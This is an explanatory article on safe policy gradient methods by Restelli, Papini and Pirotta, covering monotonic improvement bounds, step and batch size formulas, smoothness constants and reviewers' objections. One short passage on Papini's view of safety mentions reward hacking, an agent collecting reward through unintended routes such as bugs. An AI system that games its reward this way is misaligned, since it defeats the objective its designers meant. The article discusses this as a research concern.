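# Marcello Restelli and Matteo Papini on safe policy gradients: choosing step size and batch size so that learning does not make an agent worse

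## What Restelli and Papini mean by safe learning

Safe policy gradient methods let a machine improve its behaviour by trial and error while guaranteeing that each change will probably not make it perform worse. They belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (the program that makes the decisions) acts on its surroundings, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Marcello Restelli, Matteo Papini and Matteo Pirotta published two such methods, in 2017 and 2022. Both methods jointly choose the size of each adjustment and the number of trials the agent runs before making it.

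A controller for an industrial robot or a power grid may already work, but its designers derived it from an inexact model of the system, and the equipment has worn since. Reinforcement learning could retune the controller on the real system, but most of its algorithms try policies worse than the initial one before finding better ones. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, in *Adaptive Batch Size for Safe Policy Gradients* (2017), call this unacceptable in many applications because a bad policy may damage the system. Training in simulation avoids this problem only when engineers can build a reliable simulator.

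Restelli is a full professor of computer engineering at Politecnico di Milano, according to *Our Team*, the staff page of AIRLab, the university's artificial intelligence and robotics laboratory. Under Restelli's supervision, Papini wrote a master's thesis there on adaptive batch sizes in 2017 and completed a doctorate in March 2021. A curriculum vitae from 2024 lists Papini as an assistant professor at Politecnico, but that is out of date. The University of Milan's *Ricercatore Tenure Track* notice names Papini as a winner of a research post that it advertised in December 2024, and *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (Cesani, Papini and Restelli, 2026) gives that university as Papini's affiliation. Pirotta worked on the subject with Restelli in Milan before Papini arrived, and was at the French institute Inria by 2017 and at Meta in Paris by 2022.

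### Policies, rewards and gradients

Suppose an agent adjusts a heat pump once an hour. The state s is the room temperature minus the target temperature, in degrees, and the action a is the number of degrees by which the pump warms or cools the room in the next hour. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent draws its action from a normal distribution with mean θ·s, where θ is the policy's only adjustable parameter. At θ = −0.3, the agent corrects 30% of the error each hour on average. Its actions are deliberately random because an agent that always took the same action in a given state would learn nothing about the alternatives.

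The reward each hour is −½(s² + a²), a charge for discomfort plus a charge for energy. One day's record of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less: at γ = 0.9, a reward one hour later counts for nine-tenths as much. The performance of the policy is the discounted sum of rewards that it collects on average:

J(θ) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

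The test task in the 2017 paper has this same form, with numbers in place of degrees.

Gradient ascent improves a policy by moving its parameters in the direction in which J rises fastest. The agent cannot calculate that direction, the true gradient g, because it does not know in advance how the room responds or how the reward works. It runs N trials under the current policy, computes an estimate ĝ from them, and updates the parameters:

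θ′ = θ + αĝ

N is the batch size and α is the step size. Engineers usually pick both by hand and keep them fixed throughout learning. Two standard formulas estimate the gradient. REINFORCE credits every action in a trial with the trial's whole reward, while G(PO)MDP credits an action only with the rewards that come after it, which usually makes the estimate less noisy.

### How an update can do harm

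If the actions have no random part and the day starts with the room 2 degrees too cold, then at θ = −0.3, J is −3.90 and the true gradient is about −6.6, so θ should fall. A step size of 0.04 takes θ to about −0.57 and raises J to −3.18, almost the best possible. A step size of 0.2 takes θ to about −1.63. The pump then adds 3.3 degrees of heat when the room is only 2 degrees too cold, so the room ends up too warm and J drops to −11.34, nearly three times as bad as before the step. Both steps go in exactly the right direction, but the gradient gives the slope of J only at the current parameters, not how the slope changes further on. This is why Papini (2020) calls long steps risky in the doctoral thesis *Safe Policy Optimization*.

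A short step can also do damage if it goes the wrong way. Suppose the agent records only three days, and by chance the sun warmed the room on the afternoons when the pump did least. The estimated gradient may then have the wrong sign. If θ moves from −0.3 to −0.25, J falls from −3.90 to −4.30. A larger batch reduces the typical error, but only with the square root of N, so halving the error takes four times as many days, and on all of those days the pump runs the policy that the engineer wants to replace.

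The step size and batch size therefore depend on each other. A larger batch gives a more reliable gradient estimate, so the agent can safely take a longer step. If the batch is small, the agent can compensate for the worse estimate by taking a shorter step. Larger batches and shorter steps both slow learning.

### Monotonic improvement

Safety, in the sense that Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2022), in *Smoothing policies and safe policy gradients*, adopt, is a property of the sequence of policies that the agent uses while it learns. No new policy may perform worse than the one before it. Writing θₖ for the parameters after k updates, the requirement is

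J(θₖ₊₁) − J(θₖ) ≥ 0 for every k.

An agent that learns from random trials cannot promise this with certainty, so the authors ask for it with high probability:

P( J(θₖ₊₁) − J(θₖ) ≥ 0 | θₖ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The user sets δ, the failure probability.

Two assumptions turn this statement about performance into one about safety. First, the reward must encode every danger as well as the goal, so that a dangerous policy has a low J. Second, the initial policy must already be safe. Under these assumptions, each later policy in the sequence is safe because the one before it was.

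The probabilistic version is weaker than it may sound. It covers only one update at a time. If δ is 0.05 and each of twenty updates independently has the full 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one makes the policy worse is about 64%. The inequality also doesn't limit how much performance can drop when an update fails.

But the requirement is stricter than asking for a safe policy at the end. Somebody who trains an agent in simulation and deploys only the final policy can ignore how the agent behaved during training. Papini and colleagues note that the ordinary aim of maximising reward would be enough in that case. They are concerned with the policies in between, because with most reinforcement learning algorithms performance goes up and down during learning, a problem known as policy oscillation. When the agent learns on a physical system, those drops in performance happen in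 the real world.

### What a single average leaves out

Many researchers measure danger separately from reward. In a constrained Markov decision process, for example, the designer defines one or more costs in addition to the reward, such as a robot's power consumption, and sets a limit on each. The agent then looks for the highest reward among the policies that stay within the limits. Monotonic improvement involves only one number, J. A policy that does its job much better but is slightly more dangerous can have a higher J than its predecessor, and the agent may adopt it. Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how heavily the designer weighted the danger when writing the reward.

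J is also an average over trials, so the requirement does not rule out single bad outcomes. Suppose one policy earns 10 in every trial, and another earns 12 in ninety-nine trials out of a hundred and loses 100 in the other. The second policy is riskier, but it averages 10.88, so switching to it counts as an improvement. Papini concedes in the thesis that rare events can have very hazardous consequences however improbable they are, which makes safety hard to express as an expected sum. Risk-averse reinforcement learning changes the objective, for example by penalising policies whose results vary widely or by concentrating on the worst cases. A designer could ask for monotonic improvement in such an objective, and Papini and Restelli worked with others on this in 2020.

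The guarantee does not ensure safety if the assumption about the reward is false. Suppose that rapid switching wears out the heat pump's compressor, but the reward covers only temperature and energy. An update that keeps the room closer to its target by switching more often raises J, so the guarantee still holds while the compressor wears out faster. If the danger missing from the reward rises with performance, a long run of guaranteed improvements will make the machine steadily less safe, and the recorded rewards will not show it. Better gradient estimates would not help, because they would only make the agent improve the wrong objective more reliably.

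### Papini's wider view of safety

Papini's thesis has a chapter on the many things that safety can mean in reinforcement learning. It starts from a common division of risk into two kinds. Inherent risk comes from chance events in the environment, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Epistemic risk comes from the agent's ignorance of how the environment works. Papini adds active risk, which the agent creates by choosing some actions at random in order to explore. Engineers can reduce active risk directly by making the agent less random, but an agent that explores less also learns less, so it stays exposed to epistemic risk for longer.

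The chapter's first safety concern in training is agent alignment, which is whether the reward correctly encodes the behaviour people want. A designer may overlook a harmful side effect, or the agent may engage in reward hacking, which means collecting reward in an unintended way, for instance through a bug. The remedies Papini lists include learning the reward from human demonstrations and replacing or reshaping it with human feedback. The thesis places these issues within the broader problem of aligning artificial intelligence with human wishes and well-being, but its own results do not address alignment.

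Restelli and Papini follow an approach that Philip Thomas and colleagues named Seldonian machine learning. The designer of the learning algorithm is responsible for ensuring, with a chosen probability, that its output meets a condition the user states. Papini's condition is that the new policy performs at least as well as the old one. He is mainly concerned with epistemic risk, since an agent with too little data can mistake a worse policy for a better one. He offers the approach "as a complement, not as a substitution" for other safety methods, and argues that a truly safe agent would need several of them at once.

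In his thesis, Papini assumes that ordinary expected reward can express all the safety requirements. He writes that this assumption "may be too strong for most real-world applications", but defends it as a way to make the theory tractable. The experiments are meant to check the theory and are not prototypes of agents ready for use. Papini takes no position on whether anyone should use learning algorithms at all for delicate decisions, such as choosing treatments for patients, and calls this an open ethical issue.

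Restelli's laboratory, AIRLab, describes safe reinforcement learning more broadly. On *Research Lines*, a page about its current work, the laboratory says the purpose is to prevent any damage the agent may cause, directly or indirectly, during learning or after deployment. It calls this "paramount" for real-life applications. Monotonic improvement covers only damage that occurs during learning and that the reward already measures.

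### Safe updates before 2017

The idea of never stepping backwards is older than these papers, and it began with a different family of algorithms. Policy iteration estimates how good each action is under the current policy, then switches to the greedy policy, the one that takes the best-looking action in every state. With exact estimates, every switch is an improvement. With approximate ones the greedy policy can turn out worse than its predecessor, and performance may oscillate. In 2002 Sham Kakade and John Langford proposed conservative policy iteration, which moves only part of the way:

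new policy = (1 − α) × old policy + α × greedy policy

At α = 0.1, the agent follows its old policy nine times in ten and the greedy policy once. It moves only part of the way because it evaluated the greedy policy in the states that the old policy visits, and a different policy will lead it to different states. Kakade and Langford proved a lower bound on the change in performance. The bound is an expected gain proportional to α, minus a penalty for the shift in states that grows roughly with α² when α is small. If the expected gain is positive, a small enough α makes it outweigh the penalty.

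All the later work uses that argument, which subtracts a worst-case penalty from a provable gain. Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues refined it in 2013 as safe policy iteration, with a tighter limit that applies to any pair of policies and depends on how much the two differ. A tighter limit lets the agent take bigger steps under the same guarantee. In *Safe Policy Iteration* (2021), Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues tightened the limit again by replacing the largest difference in any state with an average over the states that the agent tends to visit. They also added a third algorithm, which can set a separate degree of caution for each combination of state and action.

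Also in 2013, Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta extended the argument to gradient ascent in *Adaptive Step–Size for Policy Gradient Methods*. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019), the preprint of the 2022 paper, describes their result as the first improvement guarantee for policy gradients. The general limit contained quantities that nobody can compute in practice, so the 2013 paper specialised it to Gaussian policies, which draw actions from a normal distribution as the heat pump's does, and chose the step size that maximised the guaranteed improvement. The batch size stayed fixed. When a fixed batch gives a poor estimate, the only protection is a very short step. In 2017, Papini and colleagues pointed out that short steps lead to poor performance over the long run, and that nobody in reinforcement learning had yet tried to optimise the batch size.

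## Choosing step and batch size together for Gaussian policies: the 2017 method

Papini and colleagues start from a limit on how badly an update can turn out. The limit applies to Gaussian policies whose mean action is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers computed from the state. The parameters θ are the weights, and the standard deviation σ, which sets how random the actions are, stays fixed. The heat pump has one feature, the temperature error, and therefore one parameter.

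Each parameter gets its own step size αᵢ, which may be zero but not negative. If an update moves each parameter by αᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is that parameter's component of the true gradient, then

J(θ′) − J(θ) ≥ Σ αᵢgᵢ² − c (Σ αᵢ|gᵢ|)²

The first sum is the improvement that would follow if the slope of J stayed the same along the whole step. The second term is a penalty, equal to a constant c times the square of the total distance that the parameters move. The constant is

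c = RM² / ((1−γ)²σ²) × [ |A| / (√(2π)σ) + γ / (2(1−γ)) ]

Here R is the largest possible reward in absolute value, M is the largest absolute value of any feature, and |A| is the width of the range of actions. The first term in the square brackets accounts for the change in how the agent acts in a given state, and the second accounts for the change in which states it reaches.

The constant c comes from the 2013 paper, in which Pirotta and colleagues replaced every unknown quantity with its worst case, as if each future reward were as large as R and each feature as large as M. An engineer can therefore calculate c before running any trials. However, the resulting penalty is usually far larger than the real loss, and it grows quickly when the agent looks further ahead. In the paper's test task, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes c more than 800 times as large.

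### Why only one parameter moves

Let uᵢ = αᵢ|gᵢ| be the distance that parameter i moves. The bound becomes Σ uᵢ|gᵢ| − c(Σ uᵢ)², where the penalty depends only on the total distance. For a given total, the gain is greatest when only the parameter with the largest |gᵢ| moves, so all the other step sizes should be zero.

The best step size for the parameter with the largest gradient component in absolute value, ‖g‖∞, is 1/(2c), which guarantees an improvement of ‖g‖∞²/(4c). Suppose the gradient has two components, 3 and 1. The 2013 method, which uses one step size for both parameters, guarantees an improvement of 6.25/(4c). Updating only the first parameter guarantees 9/(4c), which is 44% more. The 2017 guarantee is never lower than the 2013 one, and the two are equal when there is only one parameter.

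In optimisation, this rule is called greedy coordinate descent. It follows from the shape of the penalty, not from the task, and it makes the agent discard most of a gradient estimate that took many trajectories to obtain.

### Adding the error in the gradient

In practice the agent has only the estimate ĝ. Suppose that each component of ĝ is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. To stay on the safe side, Papini and colleagues subtract ε from the gradient in the gain and add it in the penalty. For the one parameter that moves, the guaranteed improvement is then

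α(‖ĝ‖∞ − ε)² − cα²(‖ĝ‖∞ + ε)²

The step size that maximises it, and the improvement that this step guarantees, are

α = (‖ĝ‖∞ − ε)² / (2c(‖ĝ‖∞ + ε)²)

guaranteed improvement = (‖ĝ‖∞ − ε)⁴ / (4c(‖ĝ‖∞ + ε)²)

If the error is as large as the largest component, both are zero, and the paper suggests using this as a signal to stop learning.

For a policy with m parameters, the paper gives the probability that the guarantee holds as (1−δ)^m. This assumes the errors in different gradient components are independent, but the agent estimates all the components from the same trajectories. Without independence, the lower bound on the probability is 1 − mδ, which is slightly lower. With ten parameters and δ = 0.05, this bound is 50%.

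### Improvement per trajectory

A larger batch always shrinks ε and so raises the guaranteed improvement, which means an agent that maximised only this guarantee would collect data forever. Papini and colleagues instead maximise the guaranteed improvement divided by N, because the agent runs every trajectory in the batch under the old, worse policy, and each one should add enough improvement to justify collecting it. Pirotta and Restelli (2017) use the same kind of ratio for gradient descent in general, with approximate improvement bounds, in *Cost-Sensitive Approach to Batch Size Adaptation for Gradient Descent*, first presented at a workshop in 2016.

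The error usually falls with the square root of the batch size, so ε = K/√N, where K depends on δ and on how noisy single trajectories are. Let x = ε/‖ĝ‖∞ be the error as a fraction of the largest estimated component. Then N = K²/(x²‖ĝ‖∞²), and the guaranteed improvement per trajectory is

‖ĝ‖∞⁴ / (4cK²) × x²(1−x)⁴ / (1+x)²

Only the second factor depends on x. Setting its derivative to zero gives 2x² + 3x − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is x = (√17 − 3)/4 ≈ 0.281. The agent should therefore collect data until the error limit is about 28% of the largest component. Waiting until it is 10% would make the batch nearly eight times as large and give less than half as much guaranteed improvement per trajectory. Stopping at 50% would make the batch much smaller, but the guaranteed improvement per trajectory would be only a little over half the maximum.

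Putting x ≈ 0.281 back into the formulas gives the method's two settings:

α ≈ 0.158/c

N ≈ 12.7K² / ‖ĝ‖∞², rounded up

The step size is constant because it depends only on c and x, and the best x doesn't depend on the gradient or the noise, so only the batch size adjusts. When the largest gradient component halves, as it does on the way to an optimum, the error limit also halves and the batch becomes four times as large. The 2013 method used a fixed batch size, so it had to shorten its steps instead.

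The same substitution gives a guaranteed improvement of about 0.041‖ĝ‖∞²/c per update. The theorem printed in the 2017 paper instead gives at least 0.16‖ĝ‖∞². It appears to omit a factor of 1/(4c), since (1−x)⁴/(1+x)² is 0.163. The printed bound cannot be right when c is large, because even an exactly known gradient guarantees only ‖g‖∞²/(4c). The omission does not affect the step size or the batch size.

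### The step size in the test task

The paper's test task, which has the same form as the heat pump example, is a linear-quadratic problem: the next state, s + a, is linear in state and action, and the reward is quadratic in both. Both s and a lie between −2 and 2, so R = 4, M = 2 and |A| = 4. With σ = 1 and γ = 0.9,

c = (4 × 2²) / 0.1² × (4/2.507 + 0.9/0.2) = 1,600 × 6.096 ≈ 9,750

and α ≈ 0.158/9,750 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. That is about 2,500 times smaller than the step size of 0.04 that took the heat pump's θ almost to its best value in one update. The safe step would have moved θ by only 0.0001.

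On this task the missing factor of 1/(4c) is also far from negligible, since the printed theorem overstates the guaranteed improvement about 39,000 times.

### Three ways to limit the error

The batch size depends on K, and Papini and colleagues compare three statistical inequalities for calculating it.

Chebyshev's inequality requires only the variance of the gradient estimate from one trajectory, and gives K = √(variance/δ). Pirotta and colleagues had already derived upper bounds on that variance. For ten-step trajectories in the test task, their bound is about 8,300 for G(PO)MDP and about 27,000 for REINFORCE, so REINFORCE would need batches more than three times as large. With G(PO)MDP and δ = 0.05, one update takes about 21,000 trajectories if the largest gradient component is 10, and about 2.1 million once that component has shrunk to 1.

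Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of possible single-trajectory estimates and gives K = range × √(ln(2/δ)/2). This K grows much more slowly than Chebyshev's as δ falls. But the range has to allow for implausible trajectories in which the state, action and reward are all extreme at every step. For ten steps, the range is 3,200 by the paper's formula, while the standard deviation is at most 91. At δ = 0.95, Hoeffding's inequality therefore requires more than 400 times as many trajectories as Chebyshev's, and it requires fewer only when δ is below about 0.0002.

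The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the variance that the agent observes. The range still appears, but in a term that shrinks as 1/N rather than 1/√N, so it matters less in large batches. Because the error no longer has the form K/√N, the step size is no longer constant and there is no simple formula for the best batch size. The agent must search for it by increasing N until the guaranteed improvement per trajectory starts to fall.

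For the last two inequalities, Papini and colleagues also try replacing the theoretical range with the gap between the largest and smallest estimates seen so far. They call this more practical but less rigorous. The observed gap is never larger than the true range and is often smaller, so the agent may underestimate the error.

Even the theoretical range assumes bounded actions, but a normal distribution is unbounded. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* therefore rules out the empirical Bernstein inequality for Gaussian policies. It also calls the |A| in c "problematic" for the same reason, so using Chebyshev's inequality does not fully avoid the issue.

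### What the tests found

The first experiment used ordinary gradient ascent with fixed settings to measure how often updates lower performance. Each run started at θ = −0.55, close to the best value of about −0.59, and stopped after a million trajectories. The table gives the percentage of updates that did not lower expected performance, for σ = 1.

| Step size | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000 | N = 100 |
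|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 24.2% | 37.4% | 50.4% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100% | 27.0% | 46.1% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 99.9% | 39.0% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100% | 100% | 86.0% |

Short steps and large batches are generally safer, but not always. In the top row, where the step size is 10⁻³, the largest batch (10,000) did worst, but the same setting succeeded 96% of the time with σ = 0.5. Papini and colleagues take this unpredictability as a reason to adapt the settings automatically. The table also suggests that their formulas are cautious, since 1,000 trajectories per update were almost always enough with a step size of 10⁻⁵, close to the one the theory prescribes.

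They then tested the adaptive method from θ = 0, with σ = 1 and a budget of 30 million trajectories, averaging over five runs. G(PO)MDP learned faster than REINFORCE, and higher values of δ gave faster learning. No update made the policy worse, even at δ = 0.95, where the theory guarantees improvement with a probability of only 5%. This is evidence that the bounds are very loose. The researchers conclude that practitioners can set δ high to speed up learning. That may be sensible, but anyone who does so is relying on the bounds being loose and has almost no formal guarantee.

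To compare the inequalities, they averaged the measured performance over all the trajectories of a run, so methods that improved early scored higher. With G(PO)MDP and δ = 0.95, the empirical Bernstein inequality with observed ranges scored highest, followed by Hoeffding's with observed ranges, the rigorous version of Bernstein's, Chebyshev's, and the rigorous version of Hoeffding's.

Only the order of these results is informative. The averages lie between about −9.7 and −11.9, but the paper gives the best policy's performance as −13.21, and an average taken during learning cannot exceed the optimum. The averages and the stated optimum probably describe different systems. The standard formula for a task that never ends, with no limits on states or actions, gives −13.21 at θ = −0.59. The measured trajectories were finite, and the task kept states and actions between −2 and 2, which makes the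 total penalties smaller. Papini gives this explanation in the doctoral thesis for a similar mismatch in a later test.

### The reviewers' objections

In the anonymous reviews that the conference published, Reviewer 1 asked what readers should take from the paper by Papini and colleagues. If it was recommending a practical method for safe learning, the reviewer wrote, "the results are abysmally bad", since even the fastest variant needed on the order of ten million trajectories, while an earlier method had achieved improvement with high confidence using hundreds or thousands. The reviewer would recommend acceptance if the paper was presented as theory, and raised the score from 6 to 7 after Papini and colleagues replied that they were not claiming a practical algorithm.

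That reply settles what the paper claims, but the result still falls short of the applications that motivate it. The introduction is about industrial robots and power grids, where nobody could run millions of trials with a mediocre controller. Papini later accepts this point in his thesis, where he describes such guarantees more as a theoretical certificate that policy gradient methods are appropriate than as a practical tool.

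Reviewer 1 also called the restriction to Gaussian policies "crippling", because in many applications, such as dialogue systems, the agent chooses from a list of separate actions. The 2017 paper leaves other policy classes to future work. According to the thesis, the original motivation for the more general 2022 theory was to cover Softmax policies, which assign a probability to each action on such a list.

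Reviewer 3 pointed out that the formula for N is circular, because it contains the gradient estimate, which the agent needs a batch of trajectories to compute. The published paper acknowledges that the choice of batch size is always one step behind. If the agent uses the previous update's estimate, the batch will be too small whenever the gradient has shrunk since then. With the step size fixed at 0.158/c and K unchanged, however, the gradient's largest component can fall by about a third before the guaranteed improvement disappears. The paper also suggests an alternative, which the 2022 paper develops, of recalculating N after every trajectory and updating once the agent has collected enough.

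The paper's formulas imply that a more random policy needs a smaller batch, contrary to the intuition that the same reviewer asked about. The variance limit for both estimators is proportional to 1/σ², so a larger σ requires fewer trajectories for the same gradient. A larger σ also lowers c, which allows longer steps. In the test task, halving σ to 0.5 would make the safe step size about five times smaller. The method cannot take advantage of these effects because it keeps σ fixed throughout learning.

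### Exact and estimated updates

*Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* identifies a gap in the 2013 theory. The 2013 bound for estimated gradients contains ĝ, but the update it describes is still θ′ = θ + αg, a step along the true gradient that no learning agent can take.

The 2017 theorem that adds the error ε has the same flaw. It keeps the assumptions of the exact-gradient theorem, including that each parameter moves by αᵢgᵢ, but the algorithm moves it by αᵢĝᵢ.

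For the update that the 2017 method makes, however, the gap is easy to close. If the error is smaller than ‖ĝ‖∞, the estimate for the chosen parameter has the right sign. Moving that parameter by αĝ is then the same as moving it along the true gradient with a somewhat different step size, and the exact-gradient bound holds for every non-negative step size. It gives an improvement of at least

α‖ĝ‖∞(‖ĝ‖∞ − ε) − cα²‖ĝ‖∞²

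This is larger than the expression Papini and colleagues maximised. At their step size and batch size it is about 0.089‖ĝ‖∞²/c, roughly twice the 0.041 calculated above. The guarantee therefore still holds, although the theorem as stated does not cover it.

The repair works because the update changes only one parameter. An update along the whole estimated gradient also changes parameters whose gradient components are smaller than the estimation error, so some of them may move in the wrong direction. The 2022 paper proves a separate theorem for that case.

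## Smoothing policies: a guarantee for more kinds of policy

The 2017 penalty depends on how much the new policy differs from the old one, and Pirotta and colleagues could compute a bound on that difference only for Gaussian policies. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* instead bounds the curvature of J, which is how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. In the heat pump example, the gradient is about −6.6 at θ = −0.3 and zero at about −0.59, so it changes by roughly 23 per unit of θ. The step size of 0.2 did harm because the gradient changed sign long before the step ended. An engineer who knows an upper bound on this rate of change, called the smoothness constant L, can calculate a safe step without comparing the two policies.

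### The three constants

The limit on curvature comes from the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of an action with respect to the parameters. For the heat pump, the score is s(a − θs)/σ². If the room is too warm (s is positive) and the action is above its mean, the score is positive, so raising θ would make that action more likely.

A class of policies is smoothing if there are three constants such that, in every state and for every value of θ:

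- the average length of the score is at most ξ₁
- the average squared length of the score is at most ξ₂
- the average size of the matrix of second derivatives of the log-probability is at most ξ₃

The averages are over the actions the policy would choose. A Gaussian policy's score has no upper limit, because an action can fall any distance from the mean, but distant actions are so rare that all three averages stay finite. Many earlier proofs assumed a limit that holds for every action, which excludes Gaussian policies.

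The definition also requires the set of allowed parameters to be convex, so that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The constant ξ₁ can always be replaced by √ξ₂, as Yuan, Gower and Lazaric (2021) observed in *A general sample complexity analysis of vanilla policy gradient*, but calculating ξ₁ directly can give a smaller value.

### Why random actions help

All three constants describe the policy. The theory assumes almost nothing about the environment except that rewards lie between −R and R. A 2015 method by Pirotta and others also required the environment to respond smoothly to the agent's actions, but it could handle policies with no randomness.

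Suppose a task consists of a single action a, which earns 1 if a is at least zero and 0 otherwise. If the agent always plays a = θ, its performance J jumps from 0 to 1 at θ = 0, so the curvature of J can't be bounded. If the agent instead adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to θ, J becomes the probability that the noisy action is at least zero. This probability rises smoothly with θ, and its curvature is at most 0.24/σ². Halving σ quadruples the maximum curvature, so a less random policy needs shorter steps.

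The theory still applies only when rewards are bounded. The heat pump's reward, −½(s² + a²), has no lower limit when the action comes from a normal distribution, so the engineer would have to cap it first.

### From the policy to L

Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. No reward exceeds R in absolute value, and 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), so Q is at most R/(1−γ) in absolute value.

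By the policy gradient theorem, the gradient of J is the average of the score times Q, over the states the agent visits and the actions it takes, divided by 1−γ. Its norm is therefore at most ξ₁R/(1−γ)², whatever the starting state. The immediate reward for a given action does not depend on θ, so the gradient of Q has norm at most γ times that bound.

Differentiating once more gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. It is also an average divided by 1−γ, and its terms have these limits:

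- the score times the gradient of Q, which appears twice: 2γξ₁²R/(1−γ)²
- the score times itself times Q: ξ₂R/(1−γ)
- the second derivative of the log-probability times Q: ξ₃R/(1−γ)

Adding them and dividing by 1−γ gives

L = R/(1−γ)² × [2γξ₁²/(1−γ) + ξ₂ + ξ₃]

Now suppose the parameters move by Δθ. The gradient at the start of the step predicts an improvement of ⟨Δθ, g⟩, the dot product of the step and the gradient. As the parameters move, the gradient can drift from its starting value by at most L times the distance covered. The drift begins at zero and ends at no more than L‖Δθ‖, so on average it is at most half of that. Therefore

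J(θ′) − J(θ) ≥ ⟨Δθ, g⟩ − (L/2)‖Δθ‖²

This holds for a step in any direction, provided that the new parameters are still in the allowed set.

### Gaussian and softmax policies

*Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* works out the constants for two common classes of policy, the Gaussian policy that the 2017 method uses and the softmax policy. The softmax policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(s,a)/τ), where φ(s,a) is a feature vector and the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. For both classes, M is the greatest Euclidean length of the feature vector. L⋆ is a sharper smoothness constant that Yuan and colleagues derived.

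| Constant | Gaussian | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| ξ₁ | 2M/(√(2π)σ) | 2M/τ |
| ξ₂ | M²/σ² | 4M²/τ² |
| ξ₃ | M²/σ² | 2M²/τ² |
| L | 2M²R/(σ²(1−γ)²) × [1 + 2γ/(π(1−γ))] | 2M²R/(τ²(1−γ)²) × [3 + 4γ/(1−γ)] |
| L⋆ | 2M²R/(σ²(1−γ)²) | 6M²R/(τ²(1−γ)²) |

For a Gaussian policy with R = M = σ = 1 and γ = 0.9, L is about 1,350 and L⋆ is 200. With an exact gradient, the best guaranteed step size is 1/L under the old constant and 1/L⋆ under the new one, so replacing L with L⋆ raises it from about 0.0007 to 0.005. The guaranteed improvement rises by the same factor of 6.7. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 64, because L grows with the cube of 1/(1−γ) and L⋆ only with the square.

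Yuan and colleagues removed the extra factor by using the fact that the average score is zero in every state. The reward at step t depends on all the actions up to that point, and its second derivative involves the squared length of the sum of their scores. If those scores could all point the same way, the squared length would grow with the square of the number of actions. But scores at different times are uncorrelated, so on average it grows only in proportion to that number. The result is

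L⋆ = R(ξ₂ + ξ₃)/(1−γ)²

The older dependence still appears in the literature. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with tasks where the whole history can matter, assumes limits that hold for every action and obtains a constant that grows with the cube.

The softmax values in the table are larger than necessary because they are computed for the worst action, while the definition uses only an average over actions. A softmax score is the chosen action's feature vector minus the average feature vector, divided by τ. The mean squared length of that difference is at most M², so ξ₂ = M²/τ², a quarter of the value in the table. The same argument halves ξ₃. L⋆ then becomes 2M²R/(τ²(1−γ)²), which matches the Gaussian formula and allows steps three times as long.

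### The safe step

If the agent knew the true gradient, it would move by αg, and the guaranteed improvement would be

α‖g‖² − (L/2)α²‖g‖²

This guaranteed improvement is greatest at α = 1/L, where it equals ‖g‖²/(2L). Any step size up to 2/L is safe, but the guaranteed improvement shrinks beyond 1/L. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), on language models, uses the same inequality to prove that performance never falls when the gradient is exact and αL is at most 1.

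A learning agent has only the estimate ĝ, which is within K/√N of g with probability at least 1 − δ. In the worst case the whole error points against the step, so the dot product of ĝ and g is at least ‖ĝ‖(‖ĝ‖ − K/√N). If the estimate is longer than the error limit, the guaranteed improvement is

α‖ĝ‖(‖ĝ‖ − K/√N) − (L/2)α²‖ĝ‖²

For a fixed batch size, the best step size and the improvement that it guarantees are

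α = (1/L) × (1 − K/(√N‖ĝ‖))

guaranteed improvement = (‖ĝ‖ − K/√N)² / (2L)

This result applies to the update the agent actually makes, along the whole estimated gradient. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* describes it as the first rigorous guarantee of monotonic improvement for such updates, because the 2013 theorem assumed a step along the true gradient.

With a fixed batch size, learning eventually stops. If K = 100 and N = 10,000, the error limit is 1. When the estimated gradient has length 10, the agent can take 90% of the exact-gradient step, and at length 2 it can take half. At length 1 the safe step is zero, even though the policy may still be some way from the best one. Continuing until the length is 0.1 would require more than a million trajectories per update. An agent with a fixed batch size would have to collect that many from the beginning, even though just over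 a hundred would be enough for a safe update when the length is 10.

Learning can also stop too early by chance, because one unusually short estimate is enough to reduce the safe step to zero. The user must then decide whether to stop or gather more data. The 2022 algorithm avoids this by adapting N as well.

### How much the new bound gains over the 2017 one

The Gaussian version of L does not contain the problematic action range |A| that appears in the 2017 constant c, so the new guarantee is better justified.

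The longer steps come from the sharper constant L⋆, not from the more general guarantee itself. For Gaussian policies, the penalties in both bounds contain the factor RM²/((1−γ)²σ²), multiplied by a number that differs between them. In the 2017 test task, that number is 6.10 under the 2017 bound, 6.73 with the original L and 1 with L⋆. On a task with one parameter, the original L would therefore have made the safe step about 9% shorter than under the 2017 bound.

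The gap between the penalties can also grow with the number of parameters, because the 2017 penalty depends on the sum of the absolute gradient components, while the new one depends on the gradient's Euclidean length. For 100 equal components, the square of the sum is 100 times the square of the length. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* suggests that this could matter a great deal in practice.

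That comparison treats M as the same quantity in both bounds, but M limits each feature separately in the 2017 bound and the whole feature vector in L. If 100 features can all reach their maximum in the same state, M² in L becomes 100 times as large, which cancels the gain. The gain remains when only a few features are large at once, for example when each feature responds to a different region of the state space.

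### Comparison with TRPO

In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) proved an improvement bound that holds for any pair of stochastic policies, including neural networks. The bound is an estimate of the new policy's performance, based on the states the old policy visits, minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant times the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence over all states, where KL divergence measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in a state.

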